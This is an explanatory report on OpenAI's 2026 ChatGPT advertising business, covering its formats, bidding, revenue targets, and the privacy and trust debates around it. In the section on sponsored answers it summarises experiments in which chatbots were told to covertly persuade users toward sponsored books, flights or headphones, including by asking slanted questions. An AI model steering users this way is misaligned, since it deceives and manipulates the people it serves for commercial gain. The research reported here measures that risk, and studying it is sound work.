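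The guide also gives no minimum price, which matters when only one ad qualifies and there is no second bid to set the price. Such cases may be common. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers were using Magnite's and PubMatic's software to bid for space in ChatGPT that would otherwise stay empty. OpenAI's system still controls the ads.

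### Where the ad appears

The stroller ad would normally appear below ChatGPT's answer, labeled as sponsored. At first the only format was a headline, a short description, an image and a link, according to Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*. The ad also carries the advertiser's name and logo, and a separate model writes a neutral introduction to it.

OpenAI has since added more formats. Digiday describes a portrait version that could allow three or four ads to sit side by side, and another with a direct-response element, which invites the user to act immediately. On 26 October, OpenAI opened a multi-image format to advertisers in beta.

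Some ads now appear before the user has a result. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad format on 5 October that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes it as a test of ads during the processing time between prompts. This differs from Simo's January description of ads below the answer, which OpenAI's guide for advertisers still repeats.

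The ad may also differ from the one the advertiser uploaded. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that an automated process can rewrite headlines, resize images, translate text and change which page a link opens to make the ad more relevant. Some advertisers are uncomfortable giving OpenAI that much control.

Users can choose "Ask ChatGPT" in an ad's menu to show the model that ad and have it comment on the product, using the information it has about them. When the test began, MediaPost's *Simo: How OpenAI Ads, Adult Mode Will Work* reported that Simo thought this would "reinforce neutrality". In principle, ChatGPT could tell the woman that the advertised stroller is too heavy to carry up three flights of stairs.

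OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI* on 16 September. After clicking an ad, a user can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. This is close to what Friar described in Davos.

### From contracts to bids

OpenAI first sold ads directly to a small group of advertisers at a price per thousand views (CPM). It then let others buy through advertising agencies such as WPP and Publicis and technology companies such as Adobe and Criteo. On 5 May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced a self-service website called Ads Manager and a price per click (CPC). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* dates the opening of Ads Manager to 15 April, but OpenAI wrote on 5 May that the rollout was only beginning.

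In Ads Manager, a business can sign up, upload ads, and set its budget, bids and spending pace, so the smallest advertisers can buy ads without a salesperson or an agency. By the end of August, small and medium-sized businesses made up what OpenAI called a "material share" of its ad business.

CPM and CPC divide the risk of getting few clicks differently between the advertiser and OpenAI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the stroller maker buys 100,000 views at a CPM of $20. It pays $2,000 whether 800 people click or nobody does. At $2.50 per click, it would also pay $2,000 for 800 clicks, but if only 200 people clicked, it would pay $500, and OpenAI would earn a quarter as much from the same space. Pricing by the click therefore gives OpenAI a stronger reason to predict clicks well.

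OpenAI suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 for advertisers who pay per click. It charges only for "valid" clicks, which exclude visits by the software that reviews landing pages. An advertiser's own statistics may still count those visits as paid traffic.

A click is worth little to the stroller maker if the visitor leaves without buying. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT ads were attracting clicks at a reasonable rate but that problems arose after the click. The data predate OpenAI's October description of its system, so the matching may have improved since.

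OpenAI also lets advertisers bid for outcomes. The advertiser chooses a conversion, such as a purchase or a sign-up, and the system tries to show the ad where that action is most likely. In the version that OpenAI calls oCPC, the advertiser still pays for each click, and the chance of a conversion only affects where the ad appears. The stroller maker would owe money for 800 clicks even if none of them led to a sale. OpenAI has other billing options for some advertisers. By the end of August, most campaigns used either CPC or outcome-based bidding.

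### Linking an ad to a purchase

An advertiser that bids for purchases has to tell OpenAI when one happens, through a pixel or the Conversions API. A pixel is a small piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports events from the visitor's browser. OpenAI's pixel supports events including new leads, orders and subscription starts, according to The Next Web. With the Conversions API, the advertiser sends such events to OpenAI directly, normally from its own server.

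Suppose the woman clicks on the stroller ad on Tuesday and orders the stroller on Thursday. The pixel on the order page reports the purchase, and OpenAI's system tries to match it to Tuesday's click. Advertising platforms commonly do this with a code in the link or details such as an email address. If the match succeeds, the stroller maker's report shows one more conversion. Many advertisers on other platforms use both a pixel and a server connection, because ad blockers and browser privacy settings can stop a pixel from reporting.

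The job in OpenAI's listing *Software Engineer, Ads Conversion Measurement* includes supplying conversion data, such as these reports, for ranking, bidding, targeting and budget decisions. The woman's order on another company's website can therefore affect which ads other ChatGPT users see later.

A conversion does not prove that the ad caused the sale. The woman was already looking for a stroller and might have bought the same one anyway. Companies can test this with a holdout, a group of people from whom they deliberately withhold the ad. If 16 out of 1,000 people who see the ad buy the stroller, and 12 out of 1,000 in the holdout do, the ad has produced about 4 sales per thousand people, although many more of the buyers may have clicked on it. The job in the listing includes developing holdouts and similar studies, which suggests that OpenAI's tools for this were still at an early stage.

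### What advertisers learn, compared with search ads

The stroller maker's reports contain aggregate figures for views, clicks, the share of views that led to clicks, spending, average prices and conversions. OpenAI does not give advertisers the user's chats, chat history, memories or personal details. However, advertisers can add fixed tracking codes to their links, so the stroller maker could tell that a visitor had come from its campaign for new parents. It might guess from this that she was expecting a baby, but the guess would be uncertain because context hints influence ad matching but don't determine it.

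On a search engine, the woman would have had to reduce her situation to a few words, perhaps "lightweight stroller". Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* notes that a search query states what someone wants at that moment, but usually in compressed form. Keywords and related signals also limit which ads can compete for the query. ChatGPT has more information, and its system can look for products the user has not named, such as a baby carrier for someone who has to climb stairs.

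Search advertisers get more information than ChatGPT advertisers. They can choose keywords, and Google shows them many of the searches that triggered their ads. ChatGPT's system writes its own queries, which advertisers cannot see, and OpenAI has no plans to report results by prompt, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026). This protects users' conversations but prevents advertisers from checking for themselves whether their ads appeared in suitable places.

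It also makes it harder to decide how much to bid. During the pilot, one person told Digiday that advertisers could price Google's search ads from launch because they could already see how often people searched for things. The stroller maker has no such figure for ChatGPT, so it has to run ads to find out what a click is worth.

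## What ChatGPT advertising has earned

Less than ten months after the first ads appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI said its annualized ad revenue was $3 billion. But it will probably earn less than $1 billion from ads in 2026. It had reportedly told investors to expect $2.5 billion that year and $100 billion in 2030.

### From one country to 89

ChatGPT's advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue by late March, six weeks after the American test began on 9 February, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year*. Six weeks at that pace would bring in $11.5 million, but the pilot had started from nothing, so it had probably earned about half that. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) cites a Reuters report as suggesting that OpenAI "banked over $100 million" in those six weeks, which confuses annualized revenue with money received.

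At first, only large advertisers could take part. Localogy's *Did OpenAI Overestimate its Ad Revenue Potential?* puts the original campaign minimum at $200,000. OpenAI had lowered it to $50,000 by early May, when it dropped the minimum and began opening its self-service Ads Manager to American businesses.

The expansion abroad started slowly. David Dugan, a former Meta executive who runs OpenAI's ad sales, wrote on LinkedIn that ads were live only in the United States when he arrived in early April (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*). In late June, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, OpenAI said it had thousands of advertisers in seven countries, according to investingLive's (2026) summary of a Semafor report.

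The biggest jump came in August, when OpenAI went from showing ads in nine countries on the 11th to more than 40 on the 31st, mostly because it added 31 European markets. On 31 August it also announced that ads had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue and had tens of thousands of advertisers, and it opened self-service buying in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. Rijo counted 63 countries on OpenAI's list by 24 September, and by late October there were 89. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) places the 89 countries in August, which conflicts with OpenAI's own count.

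Friar gave the latest figures on 3 December. She said annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. The $3 billion figure reflects Cyber Monday alone, so $2 billion better represents the rate on an ordinary day in November.

### An estimate for 2026

OpenAI has not published its ad revenue for the year, but the average pace between these milestones gives a rough estimate. Between 31 August and 10 November, for example, the pace rose from $1 billion to $2 billion. If it rose steadily, it averaged $1.5 billion, and 71 days at that pace bring in:

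$1.5 billion × 71 ÷ 365 = $292 million

| Period in 2026 | Annualized pace | Days | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 23 March | $0 to $100 million | 42 | $6 million |
| 23 March to 31 August | $100 million to $1 billion | 161 | $170–240 million |
| 31 August to 10 November | $1 billion to $2 billion | 71 | $280–290 million |
| 10 November to 31 December | $2 billion, or rising to $3 billion | 51 | $280–390 million |
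| Total | | 325 | About $740–930 million |

The lower figures assume that annualized revenue grew by a constant percentage between milestones, so it stayed low for longer, and that it remains at $2 billion through December. The higher figures assume that it grew by a constant dollar amount, reached $3 billion on 30 November and stays there through December.

The date of 10 November is a guess, because Friar did not say when ads reached $2 billion, though according to 虎嗅网 the rise from $2 billion to $3 billion took less than a month. Moving the date two weeks earlier would add only $20 million to $40 million to the total.

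On this estimate, OpenAI will earn between 30% and 37% of its $2.5 billion target. By 10 November it had earned roughly $500 million. It would have needed to earn at an annualized rate of about $14 billion to make the remaining $2 billion by 31 December.

The target comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on one source familiar with OpenAI's presentations to investors. Axios described the target as revenue generated during the year. If OpenAI meant the annual pace at the end of the year, $3 billion would be on target and $2 billion somewhat short, but the reported targets for later years look like annual totals.

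eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within* quotes Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm, who predicted the miss when OpenAI announced that run rate. He said OpenAI had built the business "with amazing speed" but would miss its own goals "by a country mile". Localogy reported in July that eMarketer saw OpenAI running 90% below its projections. The gap has narrowed since then, because about three quarters of the year's estimated revenue falls after 31 August.

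### The fall in price

Ad prices fell while revenue grew. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the cost of a thousand views fell 58% in ten weeks, from $60 to $25. Advertisers may have been unwilling to pay the opening price, OpenAI may have had more ad space to fill, or the drop may reflect the move to charging by the click.

The timing makes ad space and click pricing less likely to be the main causes, at least of the early decline. If the ten weeks began with the launch, they ended around 20 April. At the start of April, ads were running only in the United States, and OpenAI had just begun offering click pricing for some of them. OpenAI could still have been showing ads to more Americans, but it has not said how many saw them.

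Low demand at $60 fits better, and click rates may explain why demand was low. Peter Jaffray, who runs the Canadian agency Choice OMG, told MediaPost that about 0.6% of people who saw his ChatGPT ads clicked on them, compared with the 2% he would expect from search ads. At $60 per thousand views, a click costs $3 if 2% of viewers click, but $10 if only 0.6% do. At $25 per thousand views, a 0.6% click rate works out to about $4.20 per click, within the $3 to $5 that OpenAI now suggests as a starting bid. Jaffray's campaign was small and ran months after the price fell, so this is only an illustration. Still, $60 looks reasonable for an ad that performs like a search ad but too high for one that gets a third as many clicks.

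Extra ad space probably mattered more later. Annualized revenue grew tenfold from late March to the end of August. If a thousand views still cost $25 in August, OpenAI must have been selling about 24 times as many views as in March, when the price was $60. A company with that much more to sell usually has to accept lower prices, so in that case the drop doesn't indicate a failing business.

By August most campaigns paid by the click or bid for outcomes, so the price per thousand views no longer described most of what OpenAI sold. Google reports changes in volume and price separately, which makes such shifts easier to interpret, but OpenAI publishes neither. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks on Google's own sites and apps rose 8% in the third quarter and the average price of a click rose 4%. Together these increases explain the 12% growth in Google's search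 revenue.

### What advertisers got for their money

Jaffray's ads in Ontario and Alberta were cheap, and he was satisfied that real people had clicked on them, but none of those people became interested buyers. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* also describes the experience of Evan Engler, who buys search ads at the agency Common Thread Collective. Engler wrote that after he switched on Max Results, a new OpenAI bidding option, his ChatGPT ads had a higher click rate than his Google or Meta ads.

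Engler also posted one client's first-day results, in which the click rate was up 108%, the price per thousand views was down 17% and the price per click was 19% below the usual level. These figures can't all have the same baseline. If the click rate doubles and each view costs less, the price per click should fall by about 60%, not 19%. The figures also don't include sales. Jaffray publicly asked Engler whether he was seeing purchases yet, and Engler did not publicly reply.

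OpenAI's own evidence is two examples in its August announcement. An online shop earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, and a technology partner reported that more than 80% of the visitors its ads brought from ChatGPT were new customers.

A threefold return means the shop took $3 in sales for each dollar of advertising, but it also had to pay for the goods. If it kept less than a third of the sale price after those costs, it lost money on the ads. And if the ads caused only a quarter of the sales, as in the invented stroller example, each dollar of advertising brought in 75 cents of additional sales.

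More importantly, OpenAI chose the example. With tens of thousands of advertisers, some will do very well in any given month, through luck or because their product suits the format, even if the typical advertiser loses money. OpenAI has not published the median return or the share of advertisers who broke even. The complaints are a biased sample too, since an advertiser with a bad month has more reason to post about it than one with an average month. One small Canadian campaign, like one successful shop, is little evidence of how advertisers did overall.

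Advertisers' spending is better evidence, and it is mixed. Revenue has kept growing, and OpenAI told AdExchanger that the $1 billion excludes the free credits it has given out, so advertisers were paying that much. But with at least 20,000 advertisers, $1 billion a year averages at most $50,000 each, the amount OpenAI once required for a single trial campaign.

Several buyers interviewed for AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* in early September were still experimenting. Rajeev Nair of Lifesight, a company that measures advertising and also buys ads in ChatGPT, said money would stay in "test" budgets until the company had more data. It needs about six months' worth to model how ads in one place affect sales in others. Scott Ensign of the agency Butler/Till complained that agencies could not manage several clients' campaigns in one place. Other buyers wanted to see how they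 were doing against competitors. Monica Shukla of Mile Marker was more positive and said ads in conversations were producing additional sales for brands, though the article gives no figures.

Delayed purchases make it hard to tell what ChatGPT ads are worth. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a résumé may see an ad for the design program Canva and subscribe three weeks later after searching for it on Google. Google then gets the credit. Lifesight found that people visit a brand's website weeks or months after researching the brand in ChatGPT, but that finding is about answers without ads. If ads have the same delayed effect, early reports understate their value.

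### The goal of $100 billion

Axios reported these targets for the ad business in April:

| Year | Target for ad revenue | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | n/a |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 times |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 times |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 times |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 times |

Bloomberg reported in February that OpenAI was forecasting total revenue of $280 billion for 2030, according to The Daily Upside. Ads would therefore supply about 36% of its revenue that year, compared with 6% at most today.

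The targets assume 2.75 billion weekly users of OpenAI's products in 2030, which works out at about $36 of ad revenue per user per year. The current figure is $2.50 if ads bring in $3 billion a year from 1.2 billion weekly users, and about $1.70 if they bring in $2 billion. To meet the targets, OpenAI would have to more than double its audience and earn at least 14 times as much from each person.

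Ad revenue of $36 per user per year would equal only four and a half months of a Go subscription in the United States, which costs $96 a year. At $25 per thousand views, today's $2.50 corresponds to 100 ads per user per year, or about two a week. Reaching $36 at that price would take about four a day. OpenAI could show fewer ads if it charged more for each, but it would have to get better results for advertisers.

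Google and Meta show that OpenAI's hope of earning $36 a year per user from ads is possible, because both must already earn more than that. Google's ad revenue was $81.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the latest total available, according to PPC Land. At that rate, it earns $326 billion a year and would need nine billion users, more than the world's population, to average only $36 each. Meta (2026) had total revenue of $60.8 billion in the same quarter. If ads made up 98% of it, as they did a year earlier, Meta earns about $238 billion a year from them. It would need 6.5 billion users to average $36 each, even though China blocks its main apps.

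But they have had two decades or more to reach that level, and they earn far more per person in their richest markets than in their poorest. Many of the 1.5 billion users OpenAI still has to find will live in countries where advertisers pay little. Go's launch price in India, roughly half the American one, gives an idea of the difference.

OpenAI's ad revenue is also still tiny beside Google's. Google earns $3 billion from advertising in less than four days. Its search revenue reached $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026) reports that YouTube ads earned another $11.2 billion. Growth in search revenue slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third. Advertisers moving their budgets to ChatGPT can explain almost none of that, because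 the slowdown cost Google nearly $3 billion in revenue and ChatGPT's ads earned perhaps $200 million in those three months.

Forecasts of the market's size vary widely. eMarketer expects advertisers to spend $5.41 billion on ads across all chatbots in the United States in 2030. Localogy mistakes this for the entire AI ad market and concludes that OpenAI's goal is about 20 times too large, while AdExchanger treats it as a forecast for OpenAI alone. Even if the rest of the world spent as much again, the total would be around $11 billion. The forecast now looks low, since ChatGPT's worldwide ad revenue was already running at more than a third of the US figure in November.

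WPP Media is more optimistic. It calls ads in generative AI search the fastest-growing ad format in history and expects ads in generative AI to reach $100 billion worldwide by 2030, according to Axios. WPP's agencies buy ChatGPT ads for their clients, so it has an interest in the format's success. Even if the forecast is right, OpenAI would need the entire $100 billion, which is the total for every company in the market, including Google.

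Localogy's main argument, which doesn't depend on any of these forecasts, is that advertisers' budgets are relatively fixed, so OpenAI would have to take much of its revenue from others. It estimates worldwide search advertising at about $290 billion a year. OpenAI's goal of $100 billion in 2030 is about a third of that, though the market will be larger by then. Localogy says the goal requires growth of 110% a year, but it spreads the increase over five years instead of the four between 2026 and 2030. Over four years, the required growth is about 150% a year. Starting from the $740 million to $930 million that OpenAI probably earned this year, revenue would have to more than triple every year.

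John Battelle, who wrote *The Search*, a history of Google's rise, thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat that rise. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026), he sees a resemblance only "if you squint".

The 2027 target of $11 billion will be an earlier test. If ad revenue starts that year at an annualized $2 billion and grows at a constant rate, it would have to reach an annualized rate of about $33 billion by the end of the year to meet the target, doubling about every 13 weeks. If it starts at $3 billion, it would have to reach about $27 billion, doubling about every 16 weeks. Ad revenue doubled about every seven weeks between March and August, and the next doubling took about ten weeks.

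## Whether advertising affects trust, privacy and answers

To come near its revenue targets, OpenAI will have to show many more ads or charge much more for each. The limits it set itself in January make both harder. Outsiders can check OpenAI's compliance with some of those limits far more easily than with others.

Critics of the ads have three separate worries. The first is that an ad might directly change an answer. The second is that the need for ad revenue might slowly change ChatGPT as a whole, even if no advertiser pays for a particular answer. The third is that OpenAI might use private conversations to choose ads, even if advertisers never see those conversations.

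### The promises

OpenAI set out its principles under five headings: mission alignment, answer independence, conversation privacy, choice and control, and long-term value. Under mission alignment it states only that ads support its mission and make AI more accessible, and it is hard to think of an event that would clearly break that. The other four contain more definite promises:

| OpenAI's wording | What would break the promise | Could an outsider tell? |
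|---|---|---|
| "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." | ChatGPT recommends a stroller because its maker advertises | Probably, if the effect is direct; hardly, if it comes through training |
| "We keep your conversations with ChatGPT private from advertisers" | An advertiser receives chats, or personal details taken from them | Sometimes; researchers can see what a browser sends out, but not what OpenAI's servers send |
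| "You can turn off personalization" | Last month's chats still shape the ads after a user switches the setting off | Yes, with test accounts that have different chat histories |
| "We'll always offer a way to not see ads in ChatGPT" | Ads appear on every plan | Yes, at once |
| "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." | Staff pick one version of ChatGPT over another because it keeps people chatting longer | Almost never, without internal documents |

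OpenAI promises a way to avoid ads, including "a paid tier that's ad-free", but does not specify a price. The company could end the free opt-out and double the price of Plus without breaking this promise.

### Ads that change an answer

OpenAI responds to this worry by promising answer independence, backed by labels and by separate systems for choosing ads and writing answers. An outsider could test the promise by asking ChatGPT the same questions from two sets of free accounts, one with ads and one that has opted out. The test would need many answers because they vary between attempts. If ChatGPT named a certain stroller in 30% of answers on the accounts without ads, and ads raised that to 60%, about 40 answers from each set would be enough to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. If ads raised it only to 35%, the tester would need about 1,400 from each.

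This test would miss any influence that came through training, because both sets of accounts use the same model. Markey (2026), a US senator from Massachusetts, asked Altman in a letter on 22 January whether OpenAI had made, or planned to make, commercial agreements that would affect how it trains ChatGPT or what ChatGPT recommends. The January promise covers "ads", and a deal over training might not count as an ad. But OpenAI also says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, which would rule out such a deal. Markey asked for written answers by 12 February, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

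Separate systems also protect an answer only if nothing changes it afterwards. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people judge ads inside chatbot answers, describes PILA, a tool that rewrites a finished answer to add sponsored content without changing the model that wrote it. There is no sign that OpenAI uses a similar tool, but its description of separate models would not rule one out.

Users can also bring an ad into the conversation through "Ask ChatGPT" or a Sponsored Agent. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, spotted an early version of such an agent in a mock-up OpenAI published in January, where a traveler could chat with a cottage-rental business. He presumed the advertiser could influence that bot's answers as much as it liked. OpenAI's promise concerns ChatGPT's answers, so this would not break it, but people who trust ChatGPT may also trust an agent they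 meet inside it.

### Experiments with sponsored answers

Researchers have mostly tested putting sponsored material inside the answer, which OpenAI says it does not do. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalog of about 5,500 real titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

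| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

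People chose sponsored books about as often when a chatbot listed them first as when a search engine did, and the small difference could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to sell the sponsored books nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them. Labels and an advance warning lowered that rate by less than six percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The chatbots often played down the other books by adding caveats or describing them flatly, and people chose a sponsored book more often in conversations where the chatbot did this more.

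When the researchers offered participants a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points.

If these results carry over to other products, keeping answers independent of advertisers matters much more than labeling ads, because a label does little for readers when the answer itself argues for the sponsor. ChatGPT's ads are most like those in the chatbot with neutral descriptions, but that chatbot included sponsored books among its own recommendations, whereas ChatGPT normally shows its ad below the answer. The books also cost under $10, and people may be harder to steer when they buy a laptop or a mortgage.

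An earlier experiment supports this. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot whose answers contained no ads, unlabeled targeted ads, or labeled targeted ads. People struggled to notice the ads, and they rated the answers with unlabeled ads higher. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the answers less.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who nudged 23 models toward a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. The paper also tested ways for users to protect themselves. The most effective was a short addition to the user's question, which helps only users who already suspect that answers may be sponsored. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average across ten open-source models, and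 to zero on two OpenAI models.

None of these experiments tested the kind of ad OpenAI says it runs, which is labeled, separate, and placed below an answer it did not affect. They show how much influence OpenAI could sell if it broke its promise to keep ads from affecting answers, and how few users would notice. No outside audit of ChatGPT's ads seems to have appeared by early December.

### What OpenAI reports about trust

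On 26 March, about six weeks into the American test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates for ads. It cited these results as grounds for expanding abroad but published no figures with them. It did not explain how it measures trust, how many people it asked, or whether it compared people who saw ads with similar people who did not. In August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) again stressed the importance of trust without giving any measurements.

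A low dismissal rate is weak evidence, because someone who ignores an ad has no reason to dismiss it. A steady trust score is better evidence of whether the ads annoyed people, but it can't show whether the answers stayed independent, since people in the experiment by Tang and colleagues preferred the answers with hidden ads. The score also covers only the first weeks of a test in one country, before most of the ad formats and targeting tools existed.

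Some people worried about hidden influence before the ads arrived. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) includes an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which more than a third of the written comments mentioned trust and objectivity. One respondent worried that people trust AI too much to notice a hidden ad. The sample is far too small to show how common that view is.

### The pull of ad revenue

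OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned on 9 February, the day the American test began. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how OpenAI built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She doubts that OpenAI will keep its promises, according to the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. She does not object to advertising itself and accepts that models are expensive to run.

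OpenAI's change of mind about ads gives some grounds for that doubt. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) links the change to internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. The financial pressure that overcame Altman's dislike of ads could also lead OpenAI to loosen the limits on them.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains why its chatbot Claude will stay free of ads and how advertising could influence a chatbot's answers. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would explore stress, habits and surroundings, while one that depends on ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also rejects ads that are kept separate from the answers, because they reward a company for keeping people in the app, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that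 advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It earns its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gives up less by refusing ads, and being ad-free helps it compete. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, which Snyder wrote for the advertising industry group NAI, notes that OpenAI's biggest competitors ran Super Bowl commercials presenting ads as a threat to the integrity of chatbots. Anthropic also has not ruled out ads, promising to be transparent about its reasons if it ever needs to "revisit this approach".

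The point about time spent is sound, whoever makes it. Extra messages from a Plus subscriber only add to OpenAI's costs, but it can show ads with those from a free user. At the April price of $25 per thousand views, each ad view earns 2.5 cents, so longer conversations are profitable if answering the messages between ads costs OpenAI less than that.

OpenAI replies that it does not optimize for time spent and puts user trust and experience before revenue. It also says its long-term focus remains on products people value enough to pay for. But since January it has narrowed its ban on ads near health topics, moved some ads ahead of the result, let bids help decide which ad appears, and added custom audiences and purchase tracking.

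None of these changes breaks a principle as OpenAI worded it, and any new ad business would add formats and measurement. Still, each change lets OpenAI show ads in more places or earn more from them, which is the expansion Anthropic describes. Brockman's memo, which focuses on revenue until the stock market listing, is harder to reconcile with the promise to put trust first.

Commercial pressure could also influence recommendations without being visible in the final answer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulates a shopping assistant that asks the customer one question. A separate model that does not know the sponsor then recommends a product. In one case, one pair of headphones is more comfortable, a rival pair is better in another respect, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A customer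 who cares most about the rival's strength may truthfully answer "comfort" and get the wrong pair as a result.

When Li instructed the assistant to ask slanted questions like this, the share of sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70% across 40 cases. When Li told it only that the platform profits from one product and that it should stay helpful, no choice changed, which is somewhat reassuring for OpenAI. Auditors could miss the slant, though. A model that Li used as a judge found all 20 of the slanted cases it examined consistent with what the customer had said, and it detected the slant only when it also checked what the question had left out. Li's shoppers and their preferences were invented, so the experiment shows how companies could influence choices, but not how often they do.

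### Personal conversations as targeting data

Hitzig also worries about what people have already told ChatGPT, including their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs. The Decoder quotes her calling this an "archive of human candor that has no precedent". She warns that using it for advertising creates a serious risk of manipulation.

OpenAI replies that advertisers get only aggregate figures, that it never sells user data to them, and that users can turn off personalization. Most of that concerns who sees the conversations, but Hitzig worries about how OpenAI uses them. The company can earn money from its archive of conversations without selling it, by charging advertisers to reach people whose chats suggest they will buy.

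Markey asked whether someone who turns to ChatGPT in a crisis will later see ads based on that conversation, even if none appears at the time. He called such spillover "predictable". OpenAI's rules keep ads out of the crisis conversation itself. But in February, when OpenAI listed past chats among the inputs for ads, it stated no exception for sensitive ones. A tester could look for spillover by discussing debt on one account and gardening on another, then asking the same neutral question on both a week later and comparing the ads.

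*ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes three modes for Free and Go users in OpenAI's European privacy policy. Personalized ads draw on account data and past chats, and require the user's consent. Generic ads draw on the current chat, location, time of day and device type, and for these OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent. The third mode is free and has no ads, but it has further restrictions that the policy does not explain. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ads do not depend on past chats or memories, which fits only the generic mode.

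Conversations can also leak in ways unrelated to the ad system. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by the Spanish research institute IMDEA, which found that six of nine chatbots passed the titles of chats, or links to them, to trackers. Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active. Spain's data-protection authority has asked for a review at EU level. The study examined trackers, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI shows conversations to its advertisers, but it shows that outsiders can check some of the data a chatbot sends to third parties.

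### What rivals do

*Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that in early December, Microsoft's Copilot also had ads in the chat, and Google had them in its search engine's AI answers. Google's Gemini app, Claude and Perplexity had none. Google may soon add them to Gemini, since it is now hiring someone to do so despite its denial in January.

Meta uses what people tell its chatbot, Meta AI, to target ads on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who mainly wants to keep their conversations private may therefore have more reason to avoid an ad-free chat with Meta AI than a ChatGPT account with personalization turned off.

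### European rules

ChatGPT's ads reached 31 European markets on 24 August. A few days earlier, Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) said it was unclear how regulators would treat ads in chatbots. On 31 August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to fall under the act, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026).

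The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act because of its size, not its ads. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, as reported in PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. The company has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

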